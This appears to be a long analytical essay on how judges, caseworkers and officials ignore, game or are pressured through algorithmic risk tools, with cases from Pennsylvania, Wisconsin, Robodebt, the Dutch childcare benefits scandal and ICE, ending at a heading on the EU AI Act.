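The sociologist Angèle Christin studied prosecutors and judges who had a pretrial risk assessment tool, and the sociologist Sarah Brayne studied Los Angeles police officers who had PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023), both groups feared that these tools would monitor their performance and limit their discretion. They resisted through foot-dragging (using a tool as late and as little as possible) and data obfuscation (manipulating a system's data until the system is useless).

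*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports Christin's finding that judges in a Southern county's court effectively ignored risk scores. The judges saw the scores as limiting their discretion and taking skill out of their work.

Judges can safely ignore a risk score because a bail order doesn't show whether they looked at it. Court administrators who introduce a tool also usually have no power to discipline judges for neglecting it. A sergeant, however, can order police officers to patrol the area that the software picked, so officers have more reason than judges to interfere with the data instead of openly refusing.

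Brayne and Christin found that staff resisted a tool most strongly where managers also used it to track their productivity. An agency that starts monitoring staff to make them use a tool may therefore get worse data.

### A Pennsylvania tool that judges hardly noticed

Fear of surveillance doesn't explain every case. In July 2020, Pennsylvania's criminal courts introduced the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates the risk that someone will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. It scores each person from 0 to 18 based on factors such as age, gender and earlier convictions. People under 21 get 5 points for their age, and people over 49 get none.

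Judges see neither the score nor the risk category. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", a recommendation that the judge find out more about the defendant, typically by ordering a pre-sentence report. Otherwise it shows "NA". The state's sentencing commission hoped these reports would help judges identify people who could serve an alternative sentence.

Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. The sentencing commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached took part, and those with an interest in risk assessment were probably the most willing, so other judges may have used the tool even less.

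Some judges didn't know where to find the advice on the form. One didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Commission staff said the pandemic had derailed their campaign to inform judges.

Others knew about the tool but did not find it useful. In many counties, including the two most populous, the reports contained information that judges could get by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more to prepare, and a low-risk defendant might have to spend that time in jail.

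About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But Pruss argues that fear of losing skill or being watched was not the main reason they ignored the tool. Nobody was using it to monitor them, and most accepted sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion. Three of the four strongest supporters of risk assessment did not regularly consult this tool either.

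Nobody had much reason to penalise the judges for ignoring the tool. Courts were instructed to consult it but did not have to follow its advice, and doing so would have left probation departments with extra reports to write and no extra staff. One officer was relieved that the expected "flood of cases" had not arrived.

The tool's history helps explain why it was so easy to ignore. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public testimonies about it, most of them hostile and many about racial bias. In response, the commission removed the most controversial parts, including the display of risk scores to judges. This left judges with a vague label, and some told Pruss they would rather have seen the risk category.

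Pruss has campaigned against this kind of technology, which may have affected how she interpreted the interviews. But the commission's own figures support her main finding.

### Judges who cite the score when it helps them

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023, 44 percent of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. Unlike the judges in Pennsylvania, they could see a risk score, and they used it selectively.

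The hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and many judges relied on the score when they had no time to read the file. One judge found it most useful when it was very high or very low. Judges disregarded it when it conflicted with their own view of the charge. A judge Esthappan calls Garcia described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a defendant with a low score who had carried a gun with an extended magazine. She interrupted the public defender, who was citing the score to argue for release.

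These judges feared publicity more than they feared their managers. In two of the four counties they faced re-election, and several were afraid of seeing a released defendant in the news. One judge admitted sometimes citing the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Judges often opened hearings by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When the score was inconvenient, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral reason.

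Esthappan concludes that judges take a political risk when they release someone despite a high score, but not when they are harsher than the score suggests, because people rarely find out that a detention was needless. In the drunk-driving surveys described earlier, respondents did not blame a judge less for following an algorithm, but some real judges evidently expect that following one will protect them from blame.

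Esthappan's main claim is that judges cited scores to justify punitive decisions. But one judge cited a score to justify leniency when the victim wanted the defendant locked up. The interviews can't show which use is more common.

Comparing the two studies suggests that judges ignored the Pennsylvania label because, unlike the number judges used in Esthappan's study, it neither saved them time nor gave them something to point to in court.

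### How much tools change judges' decisions

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decision-making, concludes that risk assessment tools have had "at most, very modest" effects. It relies heavily on the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but their rates of wrongly releasing and wrongly detaining people did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

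The 70 percent figure presumably includes many decisions that judges would have made anyway. The null result is good evidence against a large effect on errors, but it doesn't rule out a small one. If each group had half the cases and an outcome affected 30 percent of defendants, a trial of this size would usually fail to detect a change of 3 percentage points.

The review also cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found what it calls small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. The odds ratio for imprisonment was 0.63, so if 50 of every 100 people would have gone to jail without a tool, about 39 would go with one, which is arguably not a small reduction. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect.

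A tool's influence on decisions can also fade. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but they appeared to use the scores less over time. The study found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. Virginia's tool had a reputation as a national model, yet *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, also used the state to study why officials so often fail to use risk tools consistently.

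Riley (2024) similarly concludes from the wider evidence that pretrial tools often do little to reduce incarceration. Where they do help, the benefit sometimes starts to shrink within months, as it did in Kentucky.

*Man and machine* treats the decline in reliance on the tool in Virginia as reassuring, because automation bias would be expected to increase reliance. That is reasonable if the concern is blind obedience. But an agency that bought a tool to change decisions is then paying for something its staff have learned to disregard.

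### A hotline score that staff opened more often

Ignoring a tool should be harder at a child welfare hotline, where staff work in teams with a supervisor in the room. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county in the western United States that introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 in December 2021. Like the AFST, which Vaithianathan helped to develop, the score predicts removal from home within two years. Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had about 15 minutes for each report. Because of a technical limitation, morning teams could see the score but afternoon teams could not.

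Haim and Vaithianathan compared the two sessions and found modest effects. When the score was available, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the cases they accepted to a less intrusive kind of assessment. The effects were concentrated in the early months, even though teams consulted the score more often over time.

Nobody broke a rule by disregarding the score, because the county had told supervisors to treat it as one more piece of information and otherwise run their discussions as before.

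Haim and Vaithianathan offer several explanations for the fading. Staff may have started to disregard the score, the model may have become less accurate, or staff may have learned to predict the score and no longer needed it. In the last case, the tool would still have influenced staff. They signed up for sessions to suit their own schedules, so someone who learned from the score in the morning could apply the lesson in an afternoon session without it. Decisions in the two sessions would then be similar, and comparing them would show no effect.

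The evidence for this is weak. The January 2026 draft describes the fading but gives no separate estimates for the early and later months. Timestamps from before the launch were too unreliable to tell morning sessions from afternoon ones, so the researchers couldn't properly check whether the two had always differed. After the launch, morning teams accepted 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent. If the sessions had otherwise been alike, a tool that reduced investigations would have produced the opposite pattern.

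Haim and Vaithianathan write that a tool may change nothing if staff are free to disregard it, and that agencies need a rule for it to affect decisions. They suggest that agencies could investigate high-risk reports unless the team gives a reason not to. That would make the score harder to ignore, but it would also give staff who enter the tool's data more reason to alter it.

### Payments that rise with a child's problems

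*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a tool that staff had to use but could easily influence. Over two years, Saxena and Guha observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 people at a non-profit agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin. The agency is part of the same child welfare system that Saxena and colleagues had studied earlier.

The tool was Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), a 104-item assessment of a foster child. Its designers wanted to give the adults around the child a structured way to discuss care. The state later attached three consequences to the answers.

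1. Foster parents tell a caseworker about the child's behaviour over the past 30 days, and the caseworker turns their account into scores. This happens within 30 days of a child's entering care or moving to a new home, and then every six months.
2. The tool uses the scores to recommend mental health services for the child.
3. It also recommends a level of foster care from 1 to 5. Foster parents at higher levels have more training.
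4. The child's needs and the level of the home determine how much the state pays the foster parents.

The foster parents therefore supply much of the information that determines their own pay. They receive less money if they truthfully report that a child is doing well, and some exaggerated the child's problems. One supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child and demanded the same for the next, regardless of what the second child needed.

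Caseworkers gained nothing personally from higher payments to foster parents, but good foster homes were scarce, the basic rate was low, and moving from home to home harms children. A caseworker could therefore see a higher score as the kindest choice if it kept a child in a good home. One consultant described a child who became severely depressed every holiday season, when a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. CANS had no place to record an expected problem, so staff raised the scores in advance.

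The shortage of places could also distort scores in the other direction. When the tool recommended a residential centre but none had room, staff changed the scores so that the child could go to a group home or foster family, even one poorly equipped to provide care.

The six-monthly reassessment penalised foster parents whose care worked. Suppose the state pays $600 a month plus $30 for each point of need (the real formula is different). Two children start with 30 points, so each foster family gets $1,500 a month. One family takes the child to therapy and activities, and the child's score falls to 15. The other family does little, and the score stays at 30. The first family now gets $1,050 a month, a loss of $2,700 over the next six months. A caseworker who thinks this is unfair can leave the score at 30, but the record will then show that neither child improved.

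Newer caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise scores without attracting attention. The state would have had trouble catching them because only people who knew the child could tell that an answer was wrong, and most of them had a reason to keep quiet.

A program director denied that staff were gaming the tool. She said they were interpreting it to make it work for families, as they did with any policy. That is a fair defence of a caseworker who keeps a child in a stable home. But some children had to go to therapy they didn't need, which also used up money from an underfunded system.

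Saxena and Guha don't measure how many scores staff changed or by how much, and only two of their 20 interviewees were case managers, who deal directly with families. But the incentive is clear from the payment rules, and the agency's data specialists had seen cases where payments kept rising.

Changing who completes the form might not solve the problem. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which clinical therapists were more likely than caseworkers to detect mental health needs. Medical training may explain part of the difference, but therapists also earn money by treating the needs they identify, while caseworkers had a reason to find fewer because they had to arrange an appointment for each one.

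### Small changes that avoid an override

Staff also adjust answers when no money is involved. In 2009, Kelly Hannah-Moffat and colleagues described how Canadian probation officers sometimes changed their answers to individual items until the overall result matched their own view of the person. Some items, such as a person's attitude, require judgment, so two honest officers could answer them differently. An officer whose client is one point below the high-risk category can move him into it by choosing the harsher of two defensible answers. She then doesn't have to explain why she overrode the score, and nobody can easily accuse her of lying.

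Screeners in Allegheny County have fewer chances to enter data that produces the score they want, because the AFST takes most of its information from administrative records. But they have some influence over which people the tool considers. Kawakami and colleagues found that some staff reran the score without a particular family member to see how much it changed. Staff mainly described this as a way to learn how the tool works, since they had received little information about it. Removing a family member could also lower a score from 18 to 17, which would avoid the high-risk protocol and its override form.

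### What altered answers do to the records

An agency that later evaluates a tool will use the scores that staff recorded. Suppose that, if officers answered every item as intended, a probation tool would rate 100 people as low risk, of whom 10 reoffend, and 100 as high risk, of whom 40 reoffend. Officers then change their answer to one item for 20 of the low-risk people to move them into the high-risk group. The table compares officers who pick these 20 people no better than chance with officers who have relevant information that the tool doesn't use.

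| | Reoffending in the recorded low-risk group | Reoffending in the recorded high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as intended | 10% (10 of 100) | 40% (40 of 100) |
| Officers move 20 people, of whom 2 reoffend | 10% (8 of 80) | 35% (42 of 120) |
| Officers move 20 people, of whom 6 reoffend | 5% (4 of 80) | 38% (46 of 120) |

In the second row, the tool looks less accurate than it is because the officers have blurred the difference between the groups. In the third, the gap between the groups grows from 30 to 33 percentage points, and the tool gets credit for what the officers knew. An evaluator who sees only the final scores can't tell how much of the result comes from the tool and how much from the officers.

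In US federal probation, records of open overrides contained both the original risk level and the adjusted one, so researchers could show that the overrides made risk levels less accurate. When officers instead change an answer to get the score they want, the records don't contain the original score. The override rate also falls, so managers may conclude that staff have come to accept the tool.

Retraining a tool on altered answers can build the distortion into the next version. If officers use the attitude item to record their general impression of a person, and their impressions are often right, the item will predict reoffending better than attitude alone would. Developers will then give it more weight. A new officer who rates only attitude will get a less accurate score, because the item's weight was based on answers that reflected her colleagues' general impressions.

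The Wisconsin data have a similar weakness. A model trained on them to predict which children need therapy would learn partly from children whose needs were exaggerated to get their foster parents a higher payment. It would then recommend therapy for similar children elsewhere, even where nobody had exaggerated.

### Why hiding the formula is a costly remedy

An agency might try to stop this by not telling staff how their answers affect the score. Saxena and Guha give some support for the idea. Caseworkers could see every item in CANS, which made the scores easier to manipulate.

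But staff who don't know how a tool works have more trouble spotting its mistakes. A screener who knows that the AFST relies on past records can be suspicious when a family with a long history gets a very low score, as happened when a glitch replaced some records with zeros. Without that knowledge, she might assume the score reflected reassuring information. She would also struggle to explain the score to a court or a colleague.

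Secrecy can also make officials more likely to ignore the tool. One of the Pennsylvania judges who wanted to know how the tool worked told Pruss, "Show me the math". Judges can ignore a score they don't understand, and caseworkers who have to use such a score may treat it as a formality.

Keeping the scoring secret also would not remove the reason to manipulate the answers, because foster parents would still know that a child with more problems brings a higher payment. Reassessments every six months would give them and the caseworkers regular chances to learn which answers raise the payment. If they guessed wrong, they might exaggerate more items than necessary, which would make the records even less reliable.

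The same Wisconsin agency had another tool, Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei), that was open to staff but gave them less reason to manipulate it. A team discusses a child's trauma, relationships and support and scores them together. The scores track how the case develops and don't set foster parents' pay. Saxena and Guha report no similar exaggeration with 7ei and found that staff engaged with it much more willingly than with CANS. The agency had also spent heavily on training and meetings for 7ei, so the lack of a link to pay is only one possible reason for the difference.

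Supervisors watch the 7ei scores, and a downward trend leads to a consultation with a clinical supervisor. If the agency judged caseworkers by those trends, they too would have a reason to record more progress than a child had made.

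## How budget targets and political orders reach frontline decisions

The Wisconsin caseworkers who raised children's scores were responding to a state payment rule. Much of the pressure on frontline staff likewise starts far above them. A supervisor who counts overrides answers to an agency head, who answers to a minister or county executive, who may have made promises to voters or a finance department. The person handling a case may see such a promise only as a default on a screen or a number of files to finish.

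### Why leaders want a tool

Agencies often adopt algorithmic tools to save money or staff time. Canada published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that 86 percent of the 409 systems were for internal use, to make work more efficient. The register covers AI of every kind, so this figure doesn't show why agencies buy decision tools in particular. Departments also wrote little in the register about how staff are trained to use the systems or how much discretion they have to disagree with them.

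Other leaders adopt a tool because they are short of staff, are responding to a scandal, or want to show that everyone gets the same treatment, as Poland's labour ministry did with profiling. The motive affects which overrides a leader will mind. A leader who bought the tool to save time will mind overrides that take staff a long time. One who wanted consistency will find any override a little embarrassing. One who adopted the tool after a child's death may not care how often staff override it, as long as they never close a case it flagged.

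Anna Kawakami, who had led the study of the Allegheny hotline, later studied the people who make these choices. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people, most of them directors, developers or analysts, at three US agencies. Leaders and developers who favoured new tools believed that doubts were widespread and stubborn among frontline staff, and described "convincing" staff of the tools' value. But the frontline staff who had tried out the tools gave different reasons for their doubts than leaders had assumed, so leaders may put a lot of effort into answering objections that staff had not raised.

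Some leaders could not find out how a vendor had built or tested its model, because the procurement contract gave the company little reason to tell them. Others worried that a score meant for staff would be used in court as evidence for or against the agency, and they rarely had a lawyer to ask. That worry would give them some reason to prefer decisions that match the scores. Some people inside the agencies wanted more debate about the tools' design, but colleagues sometimes ignored them.

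Only three of the 19 agencies approached took part, and only four of the 16 participants were frontline workers or their immediate leaders. Agencies that had imposed a tool despite opposition were probably the least likely to volunteer.

Two survey experiments under way with municipal officials in Germany and Switzerland should show more directly how officials' own interests affect what they want from a tool (Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI*). In the first, officials choose between possible designs for an automated system, which should show whether they would turn down efficiency gains that eliminate jobs, and whether they would give up fairness or accountability to be protected from blame. The second tests whether officials would rather hand a decision to AI when the decision could provoke a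 public backlash.

The researchers expect that they would, because it is hard to say who is responsible for an opaque system's output. This is only a prediction, since the researchers were still collecting data in April 2026. The drunk-driving surveys described earlier suggest that officials who hoped for protection would be disappointed.

### A savings promise in the Australian budget

Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a proposal for the 2015–16 budget. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, suspected that many recipients had earned more than they reported. Its method used only division and subtraction, not machine learning. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a National Anti-Corruption Commission report on six people involved in the scheme, sets out the steps.

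1. The department took a person's income from employment for a whole year from tax office records.
2. It divided this income equally among the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income.
5. If the person couldn't do so, it demanded repayment.

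Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and truthfully reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging the earnings over the whole year gives an income of $1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (the real rules are more complicated), $450 of each payment is counted as an overpayment. Over the 13 fortnights, this adds up to a bill for $5,850, even though the person owes nothing.

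Before Robodebt, compliance officers used mismatches with tax records only to decide which files to investigate. They reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required employers to supply details of what they had paid and when. Robodebt left most of this work to recipients, who might need payslips from as far back as 2010.

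The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015, as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal. The commission found no corrupt conduct by four others, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister at the time, and Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services.

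Once a saving is in the budget, a manager who wants to restore the old checks has to explain where the money will come from. Suppose a department has promised to recover $1 million a month and has 1,000 hours of staff time each month. If a proper review takes five hours, staff can do 200 a month, and if half of those people owe $1,500 each, the department recovers $150,000. If averaging people's income takes half an hour per case, staff can process 2,000 people. If 1,000 of those people cannot find their old payslips and get bills for $1,000 each, the department meets its target, whether or not any of them owed anything. Going back to proper reviews would leave it $850,000 short each month.

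Karen Harfield, the department's general manager for customer compliance, learned by about September 2016 that staff were applying averaging to more people than planned. She told the Royal Commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022). Under such targets, staff get no credit for finding that a person owes nothing.

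In her preface, reprinted by Tasmanian Times in *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, was struck by how far public servants had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She did not think ministers had to order every step. Ministers had also made welfare cheating sound common, but according to a summary of her findings by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), actual fraud in the welfare system was minuscule.

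### What happened to the warnings

In February 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, thought Campbell was being misled about the scheme and emailed her directly. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Taylor wrote of "a very dramatic change" over 18 months in how the department assessed income and calculated debts. That July, a senior director at the tax office asked Human Services for an assurance about how it was using tax office data.

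Other staff stayed quiet or spoke only later. Johnson (2023) describes anonymous submissions in which frontline workers told the Royal Commission that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. The submissions came late in the inquiry, when the scheme's illegality was public knowledge, so some workers may have remembered being surer than they were. But they still feared repercussions more than three years after the government had stopped raising debts in this way.

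A later inquiry into individual officials' conduct, organised by the Australian Public Service Commission, helps to explain the fear. SBS reported that the inquiry found senior leaders' intimidating behaviour had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks, and that people often saw criticism as delaying government policy. Some leaders gave junior staff more work than they could manage and then deflected responsibility for the results.

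In these conditions, a frontline officer who warns that the whole method is wrong bears a heavier burden than one who overrides the tool's result for a single family. The warning threatens the budget figure and everyone who has vouched for it, so more people have a reason to silence the officer.

An outside check also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017 and concluded in April that it was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It judged that it lacked enough admissible evidence to refer her or Withnell for prosecution. The scheme continued until November 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised that parts of it did not comply with the law.

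By then the government had taken more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people. In 2020 it settled a class action. The New Daily (2024) puts the cost at $1.8 billion in repayments and compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wrote of the "unreality" of the projected savings.

Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern how budget decisions reach the front line. The commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind promised savings and give them to the finance department to test, and that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law. It also recommended that frontline staff have a say in the design of new programmes and that senior executives spend some time doing frontline work. The first two measures would probably have done more to stop Robodebt than the others, because the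 department already had warnings from staff who understood the problem.

### Flagged files without reasons in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, staff reviewed each file that a risk model selected, so a person made the final decision. The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance, often before anyone has checked the claim, and recovers overpayments later. About 583,000 households received it in 2020. According to the Dutch data protection authority's *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, political choices made the benefits office focus more on fraud from 2011. The so-called Bulgarian fraud then strengthened this focus. A criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The government also expected the anti-fraud work to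 recover enough money to pay for itself.

From April 2013, the benefits office ran a risk model every month before paying childcare and rent benefits. Unlike Robodebt, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored each new application from 0 to 1 using dozens of indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. The applications with the highest scores went to staff.

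The regulator says in one place that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications, and in another that they checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. The office later counted about 26,000 childcare files over the 80 months in which it used the model, an average of 325 a month, so it can't have kept to 100 a month throughout. Wherever staff capacity decides how far down the list an office goes, a family's chance of being checked depends partly on who else has applied that month.

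The staff who received these files could not see which indicators had raised the score, so they could not judge whether there was a good reason to review a file. They could only work through the legal requirements and ask for documents, and a family that has done nothing wrong may still have gaps in its paperwork. New applicants had to wait for their money during the review.

She might also be more inclined to suspect dishonesty if she knew only that a system had flagged the file. The developers had built the model to find mistakes, but a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the office had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

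One of the hidden indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The model used it from at least March 2016 until October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory because the office could have managed with less intrusive information. In July 2017, the tax authority, which included the benefits office, had told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select childcare claims for extra checks. In April 2019, the head of the benefits office admitted that its earlier statements had been wrong or incomplete.

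### Were the flagged families treated more harshly?

The benefits office later studied what happened to the families the model selected, and counted almost 93,000 files, including those for rent benefit (*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, 2024). Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of these files. This could mean that the model was good at finding wrong claims, or that staff stopped payments to people who hadn't sent the right documents.

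To find out whether the model's flags led to harsher treatment, the office compared samples of flagged files with files it had picked for other checks. For childcare benefit, the comparison files were those of people who received large amounts.

| Childcare benefit files | Selected by the risk model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sent a letter asking for information | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
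| The family sent no reply or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Staff then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |

The office found no sign that staff had treated the model's files more harshly. If anything, they sent more reminders and made more phone calls. But they were also more likely to mark the family for special treatment in future, though this seldom led to another check.

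This is fairly good evidence that the flag did not make caseworkers harsher than they already were, but much weaker evidence that they treated families fairly. In both groups, most families that failed to reply in full got no reminder, so a family that had missed the first letter could lose its benefit. The government conceded in 2021 that it had applied the rules too strictly in those years. For a long time, parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the benefit for the whole year. The highest administrative court supported this interpretation of the rules until October 2019. A model that sends more low-income and foreign families into a harsh process harms them even if the process is equally harsh for everyone in it.

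The study also shows that only part of the scandal can be attributed to the model. The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were among the tens of thousands the government has recognised as victims. Many other victims came to the office's attention through a special team that had looked for organised fraud since 2013, mostly by investigating childcare providers. That team also used nationality, in some cases requesting data on every applicant from a particular country. The civil servants who later distrusted an algorithm in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment may therefore have had in mind a scandal in which political pressure and strict rules caused most of the harm.

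### A risk tool that stopped recommending release

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain many of the people it arrests while their deportation cases continue. In 2012 it began using the Risk Classification Assessment, a tool that rates how dangerous a person is and how likely they are to abscond. Koulish and Evans (2022) write that the government intended the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people who posed a danger or a risk of absconding.

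*The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, counts 19 versions of ICE's tool, or roughly one every three months. It also reports that the rate at which officers and supervisors disagreed with the tool varied with the electoral cycle. Immigration officers aren't elected, so if the pattern is real, political pressure must have reached them through the agency.

The largest change came in June 2017, a few months into Donald Trump's first term. Until then the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. Afterwards it never recommended release, however low the risk. Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* describes a Reuters investigation that linked the change to Trump's "zero tolerance" policy on illegal immigration. ICE replied that the tool could still make recommendations about bond,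 a payment in exchange for release. But according to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, the Obama administration had already stopped the tool from recommending that people be eligible for bond, so the 2017 change left detention without bond as its only substantive recommendation.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the change to estimate its effect. Releases fell from around 10 percent of all decisions to around 5 percent. Officers could have offset the change by overriding more recommendations to detain, but they followed them almost as often as before. When they did override one to release somebody, supervisors were more likely than before to reverse the decision.

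Hausman reports in *Risk Assessment as Policy* that before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release and virtually none of those to detain. Removing the release recommendations could still sharply reduce releases, even though officers usually rejected them. Suppose the tool recommends release in 120 of every 1,000 cases and officers agree in 50 of them, while supervisors release another 50 people whose cases the tool has referred to them. Together these make up the 10 percent. If officers almost never release anyone without a recommendation, removing it eliminates nearly all of the first 50 releases and leaves about 5 percent.

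This fits the idea that officials want backing before they take a risk that others will notice, but it doesn't prove it. As Albright points out, ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, and nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. Officers and supervisors may also have taken the change as a signal of what the new administration wanted, which would explain why supervisors became stricter even though they had as much power to approve a release as before.

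### What an elected government may decide

A minister could object that most of this is ordinary government. Somebody has to decide how much risk justifies locking a person up, or how many benefit claims to check. If frontline staff decide, then, as Lipsky argued, unelected people make policy one case at a time. Legislatures have long used sentencing guidelines to make sentences depend less on the judge, and Albright sees a similar idea behind algorithmic recommendations. Kentucky's legislature chose its threshold for lenient bail in public, and voters who disliked it could vote for someone else. On this view, an official who overrides a recommendation because she disagrees with the policy, rather than because of particular facts about the case, is replacing the voters' choice with her own, and a manager who presses her to stop is protecting democracy.

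This argument from democracy is strong, and it justifies some of what made these schemes unpopular. A government may try to recover overpaid benefits, put more effort into catching fraud, detain more people than its predecessor did, and check whether staff are carrying out its policy. But it has to act within the law, and the argument holds only if the people who answer to voters know what they have chosen.

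Robodebt fails on both counts. The law did not allow the department to treat an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The proposal Cabinet approved did not mention averaging, so ministers as a body could not have made a democratic choice to use it.

The Dutch government could properly decide to check more claims, and it needed some way to choose which ones, but choosing by nationality was unlawful. Hiding the indicators from caseworkers and parents also made the mistake harder to correct. An agency has a good reason to keep its fraud indicators secret, since people who know them can avoid them, but that reason applies much less to its own staff and hardly at all to the regulator.

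The immigration case is the hardest of the three. Trump had campaigned on stricter enforcement, and an open decision to detain people at lower levels of risk would have resembled Kentucky's choice of threshold, though in the opposite direction. But the rules for this kind of detention require ICE to decide each person's case individually. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge in New York found that the local ICE office had probably violated this requirement by detaining almost everyone, and ordered it to consider people individually. A tool that recommends detention at every level of risk has no threshold, so an officer who follows it isn't making the individual decision the rules require.

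ICE could instead have left the tool alone and ordered officers in writing to release fewer people. Lawyers and members of Congress could then have challenged the order at once, whereas the software change became widely known only when Reuters reported it about a year later. Officers would also have known that they were carrying out a policy and could have asked whether it was legal, but a changed recommendation looks like a finding about the person under arrest.

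That difference is hard for frontline staff to see, because a threshold that a parliament has debated looks the same to them as one that a manager introduced while avoiding legal review. Taylor could tell something had gone wrong at Human Services because she knew how the department used to assess people's income. A compliance officer who joined in 2016 would have had nothing to compare the new method with.

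## What oversight laws and changed incentives can do

An official needs time to read the case, authority to change the result, and some protection if she changes it and the case goes badly in order to check a tool properly. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have focused on authority. They have paid much less attention to time, and almost none to how employers may treat officials who override a tool.

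### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exception that matters most to public agencies allows such decisions when national or EU law authorises them with suitable safeguards.

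The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR leaves a gap. If a counsellor spends four minutes on an interview and clicks to accept the result, a person has taken part, so on a literal reading the article no longer applies. European data protection authorities have tried to close the gap with guidance that token involvement doesn't count and that the person must have the competence and authority to change the decision.

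In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Under a narrower reading, the court reasoned, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA, and the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

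The case concerned private lending, but the reasoning could also apply to public agencies. Polish counsellors changed fewer than one profile in 100, and a court might well conclude from such a figure that they had drawn strongly on the algorithm. That would give an agency a legal reason to care about its override rate. Green (2021) surveys 41 laws, court rulings and official documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, and points out that some guidance already treats near-constant agreement as a sign of an automated decision. An agency that fears a lawsuit could give staff more time to check, but it could also produce the same statistics by just encouraging a few more overrides.

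### The EU AI Act, from December 2027

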